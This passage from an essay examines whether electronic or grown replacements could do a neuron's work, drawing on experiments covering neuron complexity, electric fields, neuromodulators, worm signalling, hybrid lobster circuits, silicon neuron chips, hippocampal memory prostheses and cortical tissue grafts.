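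Like Seth, Jaeger does not think a mind requires human biology, and he allows that some minds may have utterly alien chemistries. He rules out present computers partly because metal and silicate seem too rigid to maintain and rebuild themselves. A replacement neuron that fed itself, repaired itself and made its own parts might satisfy him, but there might then be little reason to build one instead of growing a biological neuron.

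## What laboratory measurements show neurons exchange

Jaeger's case against replacement rested on how cells make themselves. Rosa Cao's argument starts from the work neurons do, and it should trouble even functionalists. In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, she criticizes the idea that systems made of very different materials could have the same mental states. The philosopher Hilary Putnam thought this "overwhelmingly probable" in 1967, but Cao thinks later discoveries about the brain have made it much less probable.

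Neurons evolved to perform several functions, including signalling, metabolism and self-modification, and often use the same molecules for more than one, so these functions affect one another. People who imagine replacing a neuron tend to consider only how it turns incoming pulses into outgoing ones, which many materials could do. Far fewer materials could perform all the functions at once and let each affect the others.

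ATP carries energy around a cell, but neurons also release it as a signal, as do astrocytes, which are star-shaped glial cells in the brain. When ATP breaks down, it leaves adenosine, which builds up while people are awake and makes them sleepy. Coffee works mainly by blocking adenosine's receptors. A designer could not simply replace adenosine with guanosine, a close chemical relative, because neurons respond to guanosine too, and Cao notes that its effects overlap only partly with adenosine's.

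Cao also suggests counting the changes a neuron makes to itself as part of its output, since they alter how it will respond later. A chip that ignored these changes might match its neuron for a few hundred milliseconds but would do worse over a day. She compares the choice of material with colour. Being greyish pink doesn't help a brain function, but there is probably no set of green materials that could do everything a brain's materials do.

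Her doubts are about whole brains in ordinary life. For a narrow ability under restricted conditions, she is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials, because far fewer of a neuron's properties would matter. She does not dispute Chalmers's principle, but if she is right, it applies to hardly anything except brains.

### How complicated one neuron is

Pyramidal neurons, the most common type in the cortex, receive inputs along branching fibres called dendrites. Neighbouring synapses on a dendrite can strengthen one another's effects, whereas in the integrate-and-fire model every input simply adds to the voltage. One reason for this strengthening is the NMDA receptor, a channel that passes much more current if the membrane around it is already active when neurotransmitter arrives. The current then lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the order and position of the signals matter as well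 as their number.

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, measured how complicated a neuron is by training layered networks of simple artificial neurons, or units, to imitate one. The neuron they imitated was itself a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex, with 12 ion channels in each section of its dendrites. The researchers fed random pulses to this model and trained networks of various sizes to predict, millisecond by millisecond, when it would fire.

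| Neuron to imitate | Network that did well | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses | A single unit | 0.997 |
| Pyramidal neuron without NMDA receptors | One layer of 128 units | 0.991 |
| Pyramidal neuron with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.991 |

The score is the chance that a network rates a millisecond with a pulse higher than one without, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The final version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives the depth as five to eight layers. *In the Spotlight*, from ELSC, the brain research centre at the Hebrew University, equates one cortical neuron with roughly 600 to 900 simple units.

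A neuron might still be replaceable with something simpler than this network. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound because a better search might find a smaller network, and they released their data so that others could try. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues, 2023) describes a smaller model that keeps about 20 fading memories of recent input, each with its own rate of decay, and combines them with new input. It reached the same standard with about 53,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier network needed about 10 million. A version that first added up neighbouring synapses along each branch needed only about 8,000.

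Doing one multiplication and one addition with each of 8,000 numbers, a thousand times a second, takes 16 million operations a second. That is close to Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for a level 4 neuron and thousands of times less than their estimate for level 5, which includes the voltages and channels in each part of the cell. So most of that electrical detail may be unnecessary for predicting when this neuron fires.

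The result offers limited reassurance because the small model imitates a larger model, so any process the larger one leaves out is missing from both. For instance, the larger model's synapses do not change through learning. Cao also points out that a dendrite can release neurotransmitter in response to a local pulse that never reaches the cell body, and a model trained on the cell body's output would miss that release.

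The scores also overstate the networks' accuracy, because a neuron is silent most of the time. For the integrate-and-fire neuron, Beniaguev and colleagues set the network to predict false pulses in 0.2 percent of silent milliseconds. That is about two false pulses a second, while the neuron itself fired 2.1 times a second. Many of the false pulses were probably just slightly mistimed, because the predicted pulses clustered within about 10 ms of the real ones. A stricter setting would produce fewer false pulses but miss more of the real ones. Nobody has connected enough of these models to make up a brain and see whether such errors matter.

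### Electric fields

When a neuron is active, current also flows through the fluid around it and produces a weak electric field. This field slightly changes the membrane voltage of neighbouring cells without a synapse. In *Ephaptic coupling of cortical neurons*, Anastassiou, Perin and Markram (2011) tested whether fields as weak as the brain's own could affect firing.

The researchers cut slices 0.3 mm thick from the brains of young rats and blocked the synapses with drugs, so that only the electric field could influence a neuron. They used up to twelve fine glass pipettes in and around the cells to apply an oscillating field and record its effects inside and outside a neuron. The field changed the voltage across the membrane by less than 0.5 mV. A resting neuron's voltage has to rise by about 25 mV before it fires, so the field could not make one fire.

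The researchers then injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The applied electric field left the number of pulses about the same but shifted their timing, so that more came at a particular point in the field's cycle. A field of 0.74 mV per millimetre was enough to shift the timing when it rose and fell once a second. At 30 cycles a second it took about 5.6 mV per millimetre, and the brain's own fields usually stay under 5. In a further test, the same slow field made four neighbouring neurons more likely to fire at the same point in the cycle.

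In the integrate-and-fire equation, such a small push has the greatest effect on neurons that barely reach threshold. Suppose a field adds half a millivolt to the voltage throughout the rise to threshold. The neuron with a 20 mV drive, which normally fires after 27.7 ms, then fires 1.9 ms earlier. With a drive of 15.1 mV, just above the 15 mV threshold, it fires after about 64 ms instead of about 100 ms.

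Whether this affects thought is less clear. In people, neurons in the hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, fire more closely in step with slow local rhythms when a memory is going to last. Fields could help synchronize them, but so could synapses. In a living brain, each neuron also receives heavy synaptic input, which the drugs had removed from the slices, and this input might swamp a change of half a millivolt. Cao notes that neurons in slices are also much more likely to oscillate than neurons in living animals.

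Neurons also differ in how they respond to electric fields. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* (2026) describes experiments on rodent and human cortex in which pyramidal neurons followed both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory neuron mainly followed fast ones. In at least one place, the cerebellum, a field itself seems to act as a signal. Basket cells there wrap their endings around the spot where a Purkinje cell starts its pulses. According to *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025), this wrapping confines the local currents, so the field from a basket cell's pulse can quickly stop the Purkinje cell from firing.

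A replacement that sent and received every chemical signal perfectly could still get this wrong, because its circuits would not produce the same electric field as a living neuron. But the laws relating currents to the field are well known and fairly simple, so engineers who knew they needed to reproduce the field could use a program to calculate it and an electrode to generate it, at least roughly.

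### Chemicals that spread

Neuromodulators are harder to reproduce, since one chemical often has several effects. Dopamine helps animals learn from rewards, and Cao cites evidence that it also affects blood flow in the brain and a person's control over thought and action. A device that supplied dopamine for one of these purposes would disturb the others.

Parkinson's disease gives some idea of how exact a substitute has to be. Many of the cells that supply dopamine to the brain's movement circuits die, and patients become slow and stiff. Pills that raise dopamine levels restore a good deal of movement in many patients for years, although no pill reproduces the timing with which the lost cells released dopamine. But the pills can also cause involuntary movements, and some related drugs have led patients to gamble compulsively, so a substitute that restores movement can still change what a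 person wants.

Neurons also signal with gases such as nitric oxide. They can't store nitric oxide in sacs, as they do ordinary neurotransmitters, because it passes through membranes. They make it when they need it, and it can affect any nearby cell. Blood vessels make it too, and Cao cites research on nitric oxide signals from blood vessels to nerve fibres. An artificial replacement for such a fibre would need to respond to these signals, even if it didn't need blood for energy.

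Astrocytes do more than keep neurons fed. Cao cites experiments in which they directly controlled fruit flies' startle responses and movements in response to chemicals. In mammals, the clearest case involves norepinephrine, a neuromodulator that a small part of the brainstem releases when an animal needs to be alert. It weakens many synapses, and the obvious explanation would be that it acts on the neurons there.

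*Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses* (Lefton, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint whose final version appeared in *Science* in 2025, found that norepinephrine does not need its receptors on neurons to change synapses. When the experimenters deleted its receptors from astrocytes alone, the synapses stopped responding to it, and three other ways of silencing astrocytes had the same result. Norepinephrine raises calcium levels in an astrocyte, and adenosine derived from ATP then accumulates around the synapse. The adenosine acts on the sending neuron, reducing that neuron's effect on the next cell.

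The same cells and chemicals also help manage the brain's energy. *Emerging roles of astrocytes in hippocampal circuitry and behavior* (2025) explains that astrocytes respond to norepinephrine by releasing lactate, which supports neurons while they form memories. Theparambil, Kopach and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adenosine signalling to astrocytes coordinates brain metabolism and function* how adenosine acts on astrocytes to match the energy supply to the brain's work.

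This is a very good example of Cao's point that signalling is tangled up with metabolism. Still, the effect at the synapse is simply weaker transmission. A program could skip the astrocyte and lower the synapse's strength a suitable time after norepinephrine arrived. That shortcut works only if nothing else depends on the steps in between. The chip doesn't need the lactate they produce, but any living neurons left around it would.

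### Signals outside the worm's wiring

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best animal for measuring how much of the signalling in a whole nervous system bypasses synapses, because it is only a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, whose synapses biologists have mapped.

Two maps suggest that the worm has a great deal of other signalling. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2016) compares neurons that have receptors for dopamine, serotonin and two related chemicals with neurons that receive synapses from cells making those chemicals. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) covers neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that neurons release, and describes a dense network with long chains of signals. Both infer the connections mainly from which genes each cell uses. A neuron with a receptor for a chemical might respond to that chemical, but enough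 of it may never reach the neuron.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly tested how neurons respond to one another. They held each worm still, activated one neuron at a time with a brief burst of light, and used a fluorescent protein that responds to calcium to see which other neurons became more or less active. In 113 worms they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Activating one neuron reliably affected the other in 1,310 pairs, about 6 percent of those tested.

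The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 worms with a mutation that disrupts the release of peptides and some other chemicals outside synapses. In 53 pairs, about 4 percent of the 1,310 pairs, the second neuron responded in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, which makes these pairs good candidates for communicating entirely without synapses. The true share is probably larger, since the statistical test was strict and many pairs may use both kinds of signal.

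The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses onto other cells, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that it does not directly connect to. The shortest routes to them through the wiring all depended on synapses found in only one of the four worms that anatomists have mapped. In the mutants, the responses shrank or disappeared, so a diffusing chemical probably carried the signal. Some signals of this kind arrived in less than a second, so peptides can do some of the fast signaling usually attributed to synapses.

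Randi and colleagues warn that diffusing peptides may carry signals so well only because worms are tiny. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance. If a peptide crossed 20 microns in half a second, it would need about 12 seconds to cross 100 microns and about 20 minutes to cross a millimetre. Human neurons also release peptides, but signals that travel this way must stay local or be slow. The worms were also not quite normal, because the genes added to make the experiment possible left them moving at a fifth of the usual speed or less.

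The mutants' faulty gene is *unc-31*, and "unc" is short for "uncoordinated", because worms with faults in such genes move badly. A worm can evidently live with its peptide signalling badly disrupted, but it doesn't behave like other worms. A change in the whole animal when an influence is missing is better evidence that the influence matters than any recording from a pair of cells.

### Different settings, the same rhythm

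Brains are less delicate than all this suggests, and they work despite a great deal of variation. The best-known evidence comes from the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, where a small group of neurons produces a steady three-part rhythm that drives the muscles for filtering food. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons. They ran more than 20 million variants, varying the properties of the neurons and the strengths of the synapses.

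About 2 percent of the circuits, or more than 400,000, produced a rhythm within the range of real lobsters. Their settings had little in common. A synapse could be weak in one of these circuits and strong in another, because other parts of the circuit made up for the difference.

This supports Minsky, since a copy need not match every number in the original to do the same job. But averaging measurements from different animals can produce a circuit that fails. Suppose a rhythm comes out right whenever the strengths of two connections multiply to 12. One lobster might have strengths of 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. A builder who set each connection to the average would get 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, and the circuit would fail. The values can vary a lot, but only in combinations that compensate for one another, and about 98 percent of the circuits that Prinz and her colleagues tried did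 not work well enough.

They also judged the circuits by a single rhythm. Two neurons can fire in step at one level of drive and behave quite differently at another. Two circuits with the same rhythm could likewise diverge when exposed to the same neuromodulator. A human brain also has to do far more varied things than produce the few rhythms of a lobster's stomach, including grieving and doing algebra.

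Variation also occurs in living animals. Randi and colleagues found that the response of one worm neuron to another often differed in size, timing and sometimes direction, both between worms and between trials on the same worm. Part of this variation may reflect differences in the animals' condition and history, so a copy might not be able to ignore all of it as noise.

Neurons keep their activity within a workable range. When a neuron has been too quiet for a long time, it can make its synapses more sensitive, and Cao notes that glia release a chemical that promotes this. The philosophers Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett argue that such compensation is enough to show that different physical arrangements can produce the same mental state. Cao also quotes the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares a brain to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape as the air in it changes. Chirimuuta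 thinks the pattern that matters may not appear in a description of individual cells. Cao doubts that anyone will find a level of description that captures such a pattern while leaving out the biology.

Compensation would help the first few chips a great deal. If one of them fired slightly too often, thousands of living neighbours could adjust to it. By the time half the brain was chips, fewer living neurons would be left to correct more errors. So a patient who felt fine after the first 1 percent was replaced would have only weak evidence about the remaining 99 percent. Engineers could build the same adjusting rules into the chips, but they would have to get those rules right too.

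### Waking after silence

The brain can also tolerate being cooled until its neurons stop signalling. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, describes how surgeons cool patients to about 10 °C and stop the heart for up to an hour to treat some dangerous swellings in blood vessels deep in the brain. Surgeons have used the technique since the late 1950s, and Hayworth refers to hundreds of reports of patients who went on to lead "high‐functioning lives".

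The electric fields that neurons produce need a flowing current, so they must vanish when the neurons fall silent. These patients still have their long-term memories when they wake, so those memories can't consist of fields or circulating pulses. A brain scan would therefore not need to record the voltage of every cell at the moment activity stopped. Hayworth imagines starting an uploaded brain in roughly the state of a patient waking from this operation.

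Hayworth, who wants people to preserve their brains for uploading, thinks most of a person's memories are stored in the pattern of synapses. The surgery fits this theory and others equally well. Cooling slows a cell's chemistry but leaves its structure intact, so the receptors, the proteins inside the cell and the astrocytes around it are still there when the patient warms up. If part of a memory depended on the state of those proteins, it would survive an hour in the cold along with the synapses. Hayworth also gives no results from memory tests, which might reveal small losses that a patient with a busy life would not notice.

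The operation shows that someone copying a brain can skip certain measurements, but not that the copy can do without the processes involved. As the patient warms up, the neurons produce fields again and the astrocytes respond to norepinephrine again, because the machinery for both has survived. Chips built without that machinery couldn't resume either process.

### How much detail Minsky could leave out

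The evidence about what happens inside a neuron is fairly favorable to Minsky's view. Detailed models of a single cell solve thousands of equations, and Spieler and colleagues matched the output of one such model using only 8,000 numbers. Such a large simplification would be unlikely if every channel in every branch had its own effect on the output.

Experiments have added to the list of things to copy outside the synapse. They rule out the simplest replacement, which would receive and send pulses and ignore everything else. They don't refute Minsky, who had already included electric fields, hormones and other chemicals among the things a copyist would have to understand. But he expected to keep only the important effects, and the experiments are much better at detecting effects than at showing which ones are important.

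To rank an effect's importance, an experimenter has to remove it and see what changes in the animal. Experimenters can do this with peptides, as the uncoordinated worms show, and disease has done something similar with dopamine. Electric fields are much harder to test because anything that removed them would probably disturb the currents that produce them. Replacing a brain's neurons with chips that made no such fields would test whether the fields matter, but it could harm the patient if they do.

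Prinz and her colleagues tested tolerance only to changes in amount, since all 20 million of their circuits contained the same kinds of parts. Natural selection has had every chance to make brains tolerate weak synapses and heat, but none to make them tolerate a neuron that never gets tired, gives off no adenosine and produces the wrong field. A lobster's ability to manage with a weak synapse is therefore little evidence that a brain could manage with such a neuron.

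Cao's claim about materials also depends on which route the engineers take, since only a complete upload can treat every chemical as a number.

| Influence | What a chip among living neurons must do | What a program for a whole brain must do |
|---|---|---|
| Electric field | Drive currents like those of the cell it replaced | Adjust each voltage for activity nearby |
| Norepinephrine acting through astrocytes | Detect adenosine and weaken its own output | Lower the strength of the synapse after a delay |
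| Nitric oxide | Make and detect a gas | Keep track of a concentration |
| Peptides | Release the right molecules and renew its supply | Send a slow signal to every cell with the right receptor |

The middle column supports much of what Cao says, because a device that did everything in it would have to manufacture chemicals, and few materials could do that. Nothing in the last column depends on a particular material. Cao would reply that simulating so much chemistry takes too many resources. She may be right. Spieler's result shows that the resources a simulation needs can fall a long way once somebody finds a good summary, but nobody has found one for the chemical influences yet.

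The experiments also covered only short periods. Anastassiou and colleagues stimulated firing neurons for nine seconds at a time, and Randi and colleagues recorded from each worm for up to 40 minutes. An influence that took a month to change how a neuron responded would not have shown up in either experiment, but it could make a large difference to someone who expected to use the new brain for 40 years.

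## Experiments that put electronic parts in place of neurons

The most direct way to test whether an electronic circuit can do a neuron's job is to replace the neuron with the circuit and see whether the other cells keep working. A team at the University of California, San Diego, did this in the late 1990s, using the spiny lobster's version of the stomach circuit that Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) later simulated.

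### An electronic neuron among lobster cells

One cell in this circuit, the anterior burster, sets the pace. Electrical synapses, which carry current directly from cell to cell, connect it to two others, the pyloric dilators. The remaining cells fire in turn after these three, and the cycle repeats about once a second. According to UCSD (1999), the circuit has 14 neurons.

A full biological description of one such cell involves hundreds of variables. As Abarbanel (2000), in *Small Networks of Biological and Electronic Neurons*, explained, the team's recordings suggested that three to five would capture the activity of a single cell. Pinto, Varona and colleagues, in *Synchronous Behavior of Two Coupled Electronic Neurons*, give the equations. With their constants, the three-variable version is:

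dx/dt = y + 3x² − x³ − 0.99z + 3.024

dy/dt = 1.01 − 5.0128x² − y

dz/dt = 0.00215 × (3.966(x + 1.605) − z)

Here x stands for the cell's voltage, y for a fast current and z for a slow one. The small number at the start of the third equation makes z slow. While the cell is firing, z rises slowly, and because the first equation subtracts z, the firing eventually stops. Then z falls slowly until the next burst begins. A fourth, even slower variable makes the bursts irregular, as they are in a real cell cut off from its neighbours.

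The team built an analogue circuit that solves these equations with changing voltages instead of a stored program. Its parts cost $7.50 at Radio Shack and matched the intended constants only to within about 5 percent.

To connect the circuit to a living neuron, the researchers pushed two fine glass electrodes into the cell, one to measure its voltage and one to inject current. The injected current depended on the difference between the neuron's voltage and the circuit's, and the circuit received an equal and opposite current, as it would through an electrical synapse. For a chemical synapse, experimenters can have a computer calculate and inject the current that the neurotransmitter would have caused. The electronic neuron therefore never had to detect or release a chemical.

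The rhythm broke down when the researchers removed crucial neurons, but the whole network returned to normal when they added the electronic one, according to UCSD. "We've created lobster 'epilepsy' and then cured it," Abarbanel said. Pinto and colleagues describe one of these replacements more narrowly, saying that the electronic neuron replaced the anterior burster in its interactions with an isolated pair of living dilator neurons.

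UCSD also announced, incorrectly, that artificial and biological neurons had never worked together in a network before. Renaud-Le Masson, Le Masson and colleagues had already joined computer models to living neurons in real time in *Hybrid Circuits of Interacting Computer Model and Biological Neurons* (1992). Pinto and colleagues credit the same group with replacing several kinds of cell in this circuit, one at a time, with a much more detailed digital model, which reproduced many aspects of the rhythm. The San Diego team's contribution was to show how simple the substitute could be.

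### How much a restored rhythm proves

This circuit keeps its rhythm despite considerable interference. In *Intrinsic noise reveals the stability of a neuronal network*, Reyes, Huerta and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 11 lobsters in which experimenters had injected current to cancel one of the circuit's strongest synapses, and sometimes to reverse its effect. They estimated roughly what fraction of a small disturbance to the rhythm survives into the next cycle. A fraction above 1 would mean that disturbances grow. All 55 estimates fell between 0.45 and 0.9, with no trend as the synapse weakened, although the margin of error extended past 1 in 13 cases.

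An electronic neuron could therefore get that connection completely wrong and still leave the lobster with a stable rhythm. The San Diego result is still useful evidence. Removing the neurons destroyed the rhythm, so the circuit must have supplied something the network needed, though many different circuits might have supplied it. Reyes and colleagues suspect that the cancelled synapse matters for fine timing in a living animal, which a test of stability would miss.

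The living cells may also do some of the repair. Prinz and Marder, in *Coupling a model neuron to a rhythmic biological circuit*, connected an extra model neuron to a lobster's circuit in a way that slowed the rhythm. Over the following hours, the living neurons sped up. If a rhythm looks right a day after a replacement, the neurons not yet replaced may be partly responsible.

The team said its next step would be to replace the other neurons gradually, which would have been a 14-cell version of Chalmers's series. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Ray Kurzweil called the experiments "not definitive" but thought they suggested the models were "pretty close". He also argued that engineers could copy a whole brain by understanding only its local processes, and imagined a copy of himself running in 2035.

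One lobster neuron is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. Signals differ in size and shape from cell to cell, so the San Diego team adjusted its circuit's output to suit the neuron it was joining. In *Automatic calibration for hybrid circuits of living and artificial neurons*, Reyes-Sánchez, Elices and colleagues (2017) note that doing this by hand is slow and can damage cells that will not survive long anyway. They propose automating the process, which would be necessary to replace all 86 billion neurons in a human brain.

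### Chips fitted to rat neurons

In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues tried to copy particular mammalian cells. They took one neuron from a rat's hippocampus and another from the part of the brainstem that controls breathing, injected a complicated, changing current into each, and recorded the voltage. A computer then searched for settings that would make the equations of their analogue chip follow just under a second of that recording. They kept those settings and used the equations to predict how the cells would respond to 60 different patterns of current.

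This is a practical answer to Schulman's complaint that neurons have no specification. The predicted voltages matched the real ones by 94 to 97 percent, and Abu-Hassan and colleagues say they transferred the "complete dynamics" of the cells.

A high match in voltage is easy to get, however, because the measure compares the typical error with the full height of a pulse, and a neuron spends most of its time between pulses. If a cell fires ten times a second and each pulse lasts a millisecond, a model that never fired would be wrong only 1 percent of the time and would score about 90 percent.

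Abu-Hassan and colleagues also report how often the predicted pulses coincided with real ones, on a scale where 100 percent is perfect and 0 is chance. In their examples, the hippocampal neuron scored 29 and 43 percent and the breathing neuron 71 and 56 percent. A perfect score may be out of reach, because a living neuron doesn't fire at exactly the same moments each time it receives the same current. Even so, a chip that scores below 50 percent is far from the perfect chips in Chalmers's argument.

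The model of the breathing neuron made its largest errors when the experimenters injected stronger negative currents than they had used while fitting it. Schulman worried that a copy might fail in conditions nobody had thought to test, and a mild version of that failure occurred with a single cell within seconds.

The chip also treats the neuron as a single compartment. The current went straight into the cell body, whereas in a living brain most signals arrive on the dendrites, and the model leaves out several channels found mainly there. Abu-Hassan and colleagues propose adding a second compartment. They did not implant a chip in a rat to replace the cell it imitated. They aim to develop a medical implant that would restore the link between breathing and heartbeat in people with heart failure.

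### Devices that speak the cell's language

Other engineers have tried to make electronic signals more like a neuron's. Many artificial neurons use memristors, components whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. Memristors usually need 0.2 to 2 volts to switch, while a neuron's pulse is about 0.1 volts. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Bioinspired bio-voltage memristors*, used protein nanowires from a bacterium to lower the switching voltage to the biological range.

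UMass Amherst engineers later built a complete artificial neuron with these nanowires. *Constructing artificial neurons with functional parameters comprehensively matching biological values* (Fu, Gao et al., 2025) reports that its pulses match those of living neurons in size, energy and timing, and that chemicals in the surrounding fluid change its firing much as neuromodulators would. The engineers also connected it to a living cell and used it to process the cell's signals, though The Debrief quotes them calling this link preliminary. Responding to chemicals is progress on the problem that the lobster experiments avoided, but a replacement neuron would also need to release them.

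In April 2026, engineers at Northwestern University reported a printed artificial neuron that can exchange signals with mouse brain cells. According to Live Science's *Scientists invent artificial neurons that 'talk' to real brain cells*, earlier devices made of soft materials tended to fire too slowly, and hard ones too fast. The Northwestern team printed flakes of a semiconductor and graphene onto a flexible plastic, and used the plastic to control how the current flowed.

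A device can also resemble neurons without being connected to any. *Artificial transneurons emulate neuronal activity in different areas of brain cortex* (2025) describes a single memristor device that engineers can tune to fire in the irregular style of neurons from any of three areas of a monkey's cortex. Matching a neuron's style of firing is much easier than matching the neuron itself, since a device can fire in the same style while producing a completely different sequence of spikes.

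Some devices drive living tissue without replacing any of it. In *Generation of Locomotor-Like Activity in the Isolated Rat Spinal Cord*, an electronic rhythm generator stimulated two points in a newborn rat's spinal cord that had been removed and kept alive. The cord responded with the alternating left and right activity of walking. The cord's own neurons still produced most of this activity, since two electrodes were enough to set off a pattern involving many cells.

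### Power

*Qualitative-Modeling-Based Silicon Neurons and Their Networks* gives the brain's power use as 20 watts. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is 0.23 nanowatts (nW, billionths of a watt) each. The breathing-neuron chip used 139 nW while firing 240 times a second, about 600 times as much. Replacing every neuron with such a chip firing at that rate would take 12 kilowatts, as much as several electric kettles use.

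Neurons in the brain fire much less often than that on average. The chip used 579 trillionths of a joule, or picojoules (pJ), for each pulse. *Low-Power Memristor for Neuromorphic Computing* describes a far more frugal artificial neuron, made from a single memristor. Here is what each would need if its power fell in proportion to its firing rate:

| Artificial neuron | Energy per pulse | Power at 1 pulse a second | Power at 240 pulses a second |
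|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing-neuron chip | 579 pJ | 0.58 nW | 139 nW |
| Single memristor | 0.01 pJ | 0.00001 nW | 0.0024 nW |
| One neuron's share of 20 watts | – | 0.23 nW | 0.23 nW |

At one pulse a second, the chip uses only two and a half times its share of power. The true figure is probably higher, since most circuits draw some power even between pulses. But Abu-Hassan and colleagues had not tried to minimize the chip's power consumption, so it may be possible to reduce it.

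The memristor is well within the limit, but it imitates only an integrate-and-fire neuron. Neither figure includes synapses. If the brain has a hundred trillion of them, as Minsky estimated, each one's share of the 20 watts is a fifth of a trillionth of a watt, which must cover the power needed for detecting signals, sending them and learning from them.

These analogue devices at least make the power problem look less hopeless than it did for digital chips. A digital chip running Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 would need about a tenth of a watt for each neuron, some 700,000 times as much as the breathing-neuron chip at its fastest. But an analogue circuit can do only what its wiring allows, so when someone finds a mistake in its model, it can't always run a corrected one as a digital chip can.

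### A cell a metre long

In *Uploading by the Nanoreplacement Procedure*, Joe Strout (1995) considers a plan to inject billions of microscopic machines into the brain. Each would settle beside a neuron, learn to predict its every response by watching it, then kill the neuron and take over. Strout objects that a neuron may receive signals many millimetres from its cell body and send them as far as a metre. A machine smaller than a cell could not reach all those places. It would have to grow to the neuron's size and shape.

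The machine could not use the dead cell's fibres, because an axon cut off from its cell body breaks down within days. Smaller machines, one at each synapse, could exchange signals by wire or radio, but each would need power, and the wires would have to pass through gaps between cells that are mostly tens of nanometres wide. The cell bodies are crowded as well. In a 1.2-litre brain, each neuron's share of the volume is a cube about 24 micrometres across, which also has to hold the neuron's branches, its glial cells and its share of the blood vessels.

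The difficulty would ease as the replacement went on. Once two distant neurons were both electronic, an ordinary wire could join them by any convenient route, and the synapses between them would no longer need separate machines. The partly replaced brain is therefore the hardest stage to engineer, and Chalmers's argument depends on that stage. Moravec's surgeon avoids most of this difficulty by keeping the computer outside the skull, but his electrodes still have to reach every place where living tissue meets simulated tissue.

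The electronic parts that people already use are mainly at the edges of the nervous system. Hair cells in the inner ear turn sound into signals for the auditory nerve, and a cochlear implant does this work when they have died. In a healthy ear, about 3,500 cells do most of it, while the implant has around 20 electrodes. Many users can follow speech in a quiet room, though music often sounds poor. The auditory nerve and the brain are still living tissue.

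### A memory prosthesis that replaces nothing

The device most closely involved in the human mind is a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus. Robert Hampson and colleagues reported a trial of it in 2018. Their patients had epilepsy and already had electrodes in the hippocampus to locate their seizures. They looked at a picture and, after a short delay, had to pick it out from several others.

While the patients did this, the researchers recorded from two neighbouring regions of the hippocampus, CA3 and CA1. CA3 sends signals to CA1, and the researchers trained a computer model for each patient to predict how CA1 fired in response on the trials that the patient got right. In later trials they stimulated CA1 with the predicted pattern while the patient was looking at the picture. Performance rose by 37 percent over the baseline. On a separate test of recognizing pictures after a longer delay,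 up to 75 minutes, it rose by 35 percent. A 37 percent gain would take someone from 50 right answers in 100 to about 68.

A 2024 trial by Brent Roeder, Hampson and colleagues had more mixed results. They gave 14 patients a fixed pattern of stimulation for each category of picture, such as animals or buildings. Memory changed significantly in about 22 percent of the combinations of patient and category, improving about twice as often as it got worse. Among patients with poor memories who received stimulation on both sides of the brain, improvements outnumbered declines by more than four to one.

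This device removes no brain tissue, although people sometimes call it an artificial hippocampus. The model imitates the signals from CA3 to CA1, and its output goes into the patient's own CA1 cells, which still have to store the memory. Theodore Berger's group came slightly closer to replacement in a 2011 experiment on rats. They disrupted the hippocampus with a drug, and stimulation with the model's pattern restored some of the lost performance. However, the disrupted cells were still there, and the stimulation worked through them.

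The trials support one of Moravec's assumptions. A program can learn a useful part of how one region of a human brain affects another from the signals that pass between them, even if no one knows how those signals represent a picture.

### Replacing cortex with cortex

The biologist Jean Hébert wants to replace large parts of the brain with living tissue rather than electronics. He proposes to remove a small piece of an ageing or damaged cortex, fill the gap with young tissue grown from stem cells, wait for the rest of the brain to start using it, then move on to another piece. In 2024 he joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, to run a programme on repairing the cortex with grown tissue.

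The work is at an early stage. In an experiment described in 2023, Hébert and colleagues removed some cortex from adult mice and filled the space with cells from mouse embryos. Blood vessels grew into the grafts within a week. Within a month the new neurons were active, had sent fibres to appropriate parts of the brain, and responded to things the mice saw. These responses don't show that the new neurons helped the mice to see.

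New tissue would not contain the patient's memories, so Hébert is counting on the brain to move its functions around as the old tissue is replaced. Some evidence suggests that it can. People with slow-growing tumours in areas that normally handle speech can often still talk, and scans show that other areas have taken over some of the work. A fast injury of the same size, such as a stroke, often leaves a person unable to speak. However, this evidence concerns skills, and nobody knows whether the memory of a particular summer would also survive.

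Hébert's procedure keeps the material but lets the connections form afresh, whereas Chalmers's replaces the material and preserves every connection. Seth and Jaeger would have little reason to doubt that Hébert's patient was conscious. But Chalmers's principle would not guarantee that the patient's experience stayed the same, because the new cortex would not be a functional isomorph of the old one.

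This makes the procedure a useful comparison for anyone who later tries electronics. If patients with grown tissue lost their memories or changed in character, the same changes in a patient with chips would not show that silicon was at fault. If patients with grown tissue kept their memories and character, that would suggest that people can survive the gradual loss of their original neurons. Their families would probably stop wondering whether they were the same people, but the philosophical question would remain unsettled.

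### Function and experience

All of these experiments measure what a system does. Nobody claims to know whether the lobster's 14 neurons have any experience even when they are all alive, so restoring their rhythm can't show that experience has returned. The memory trials involve people, who can say what they experience, but the patients kept all their neurons, so we can't learn from their reports what having an artificial hippocampus would be like.

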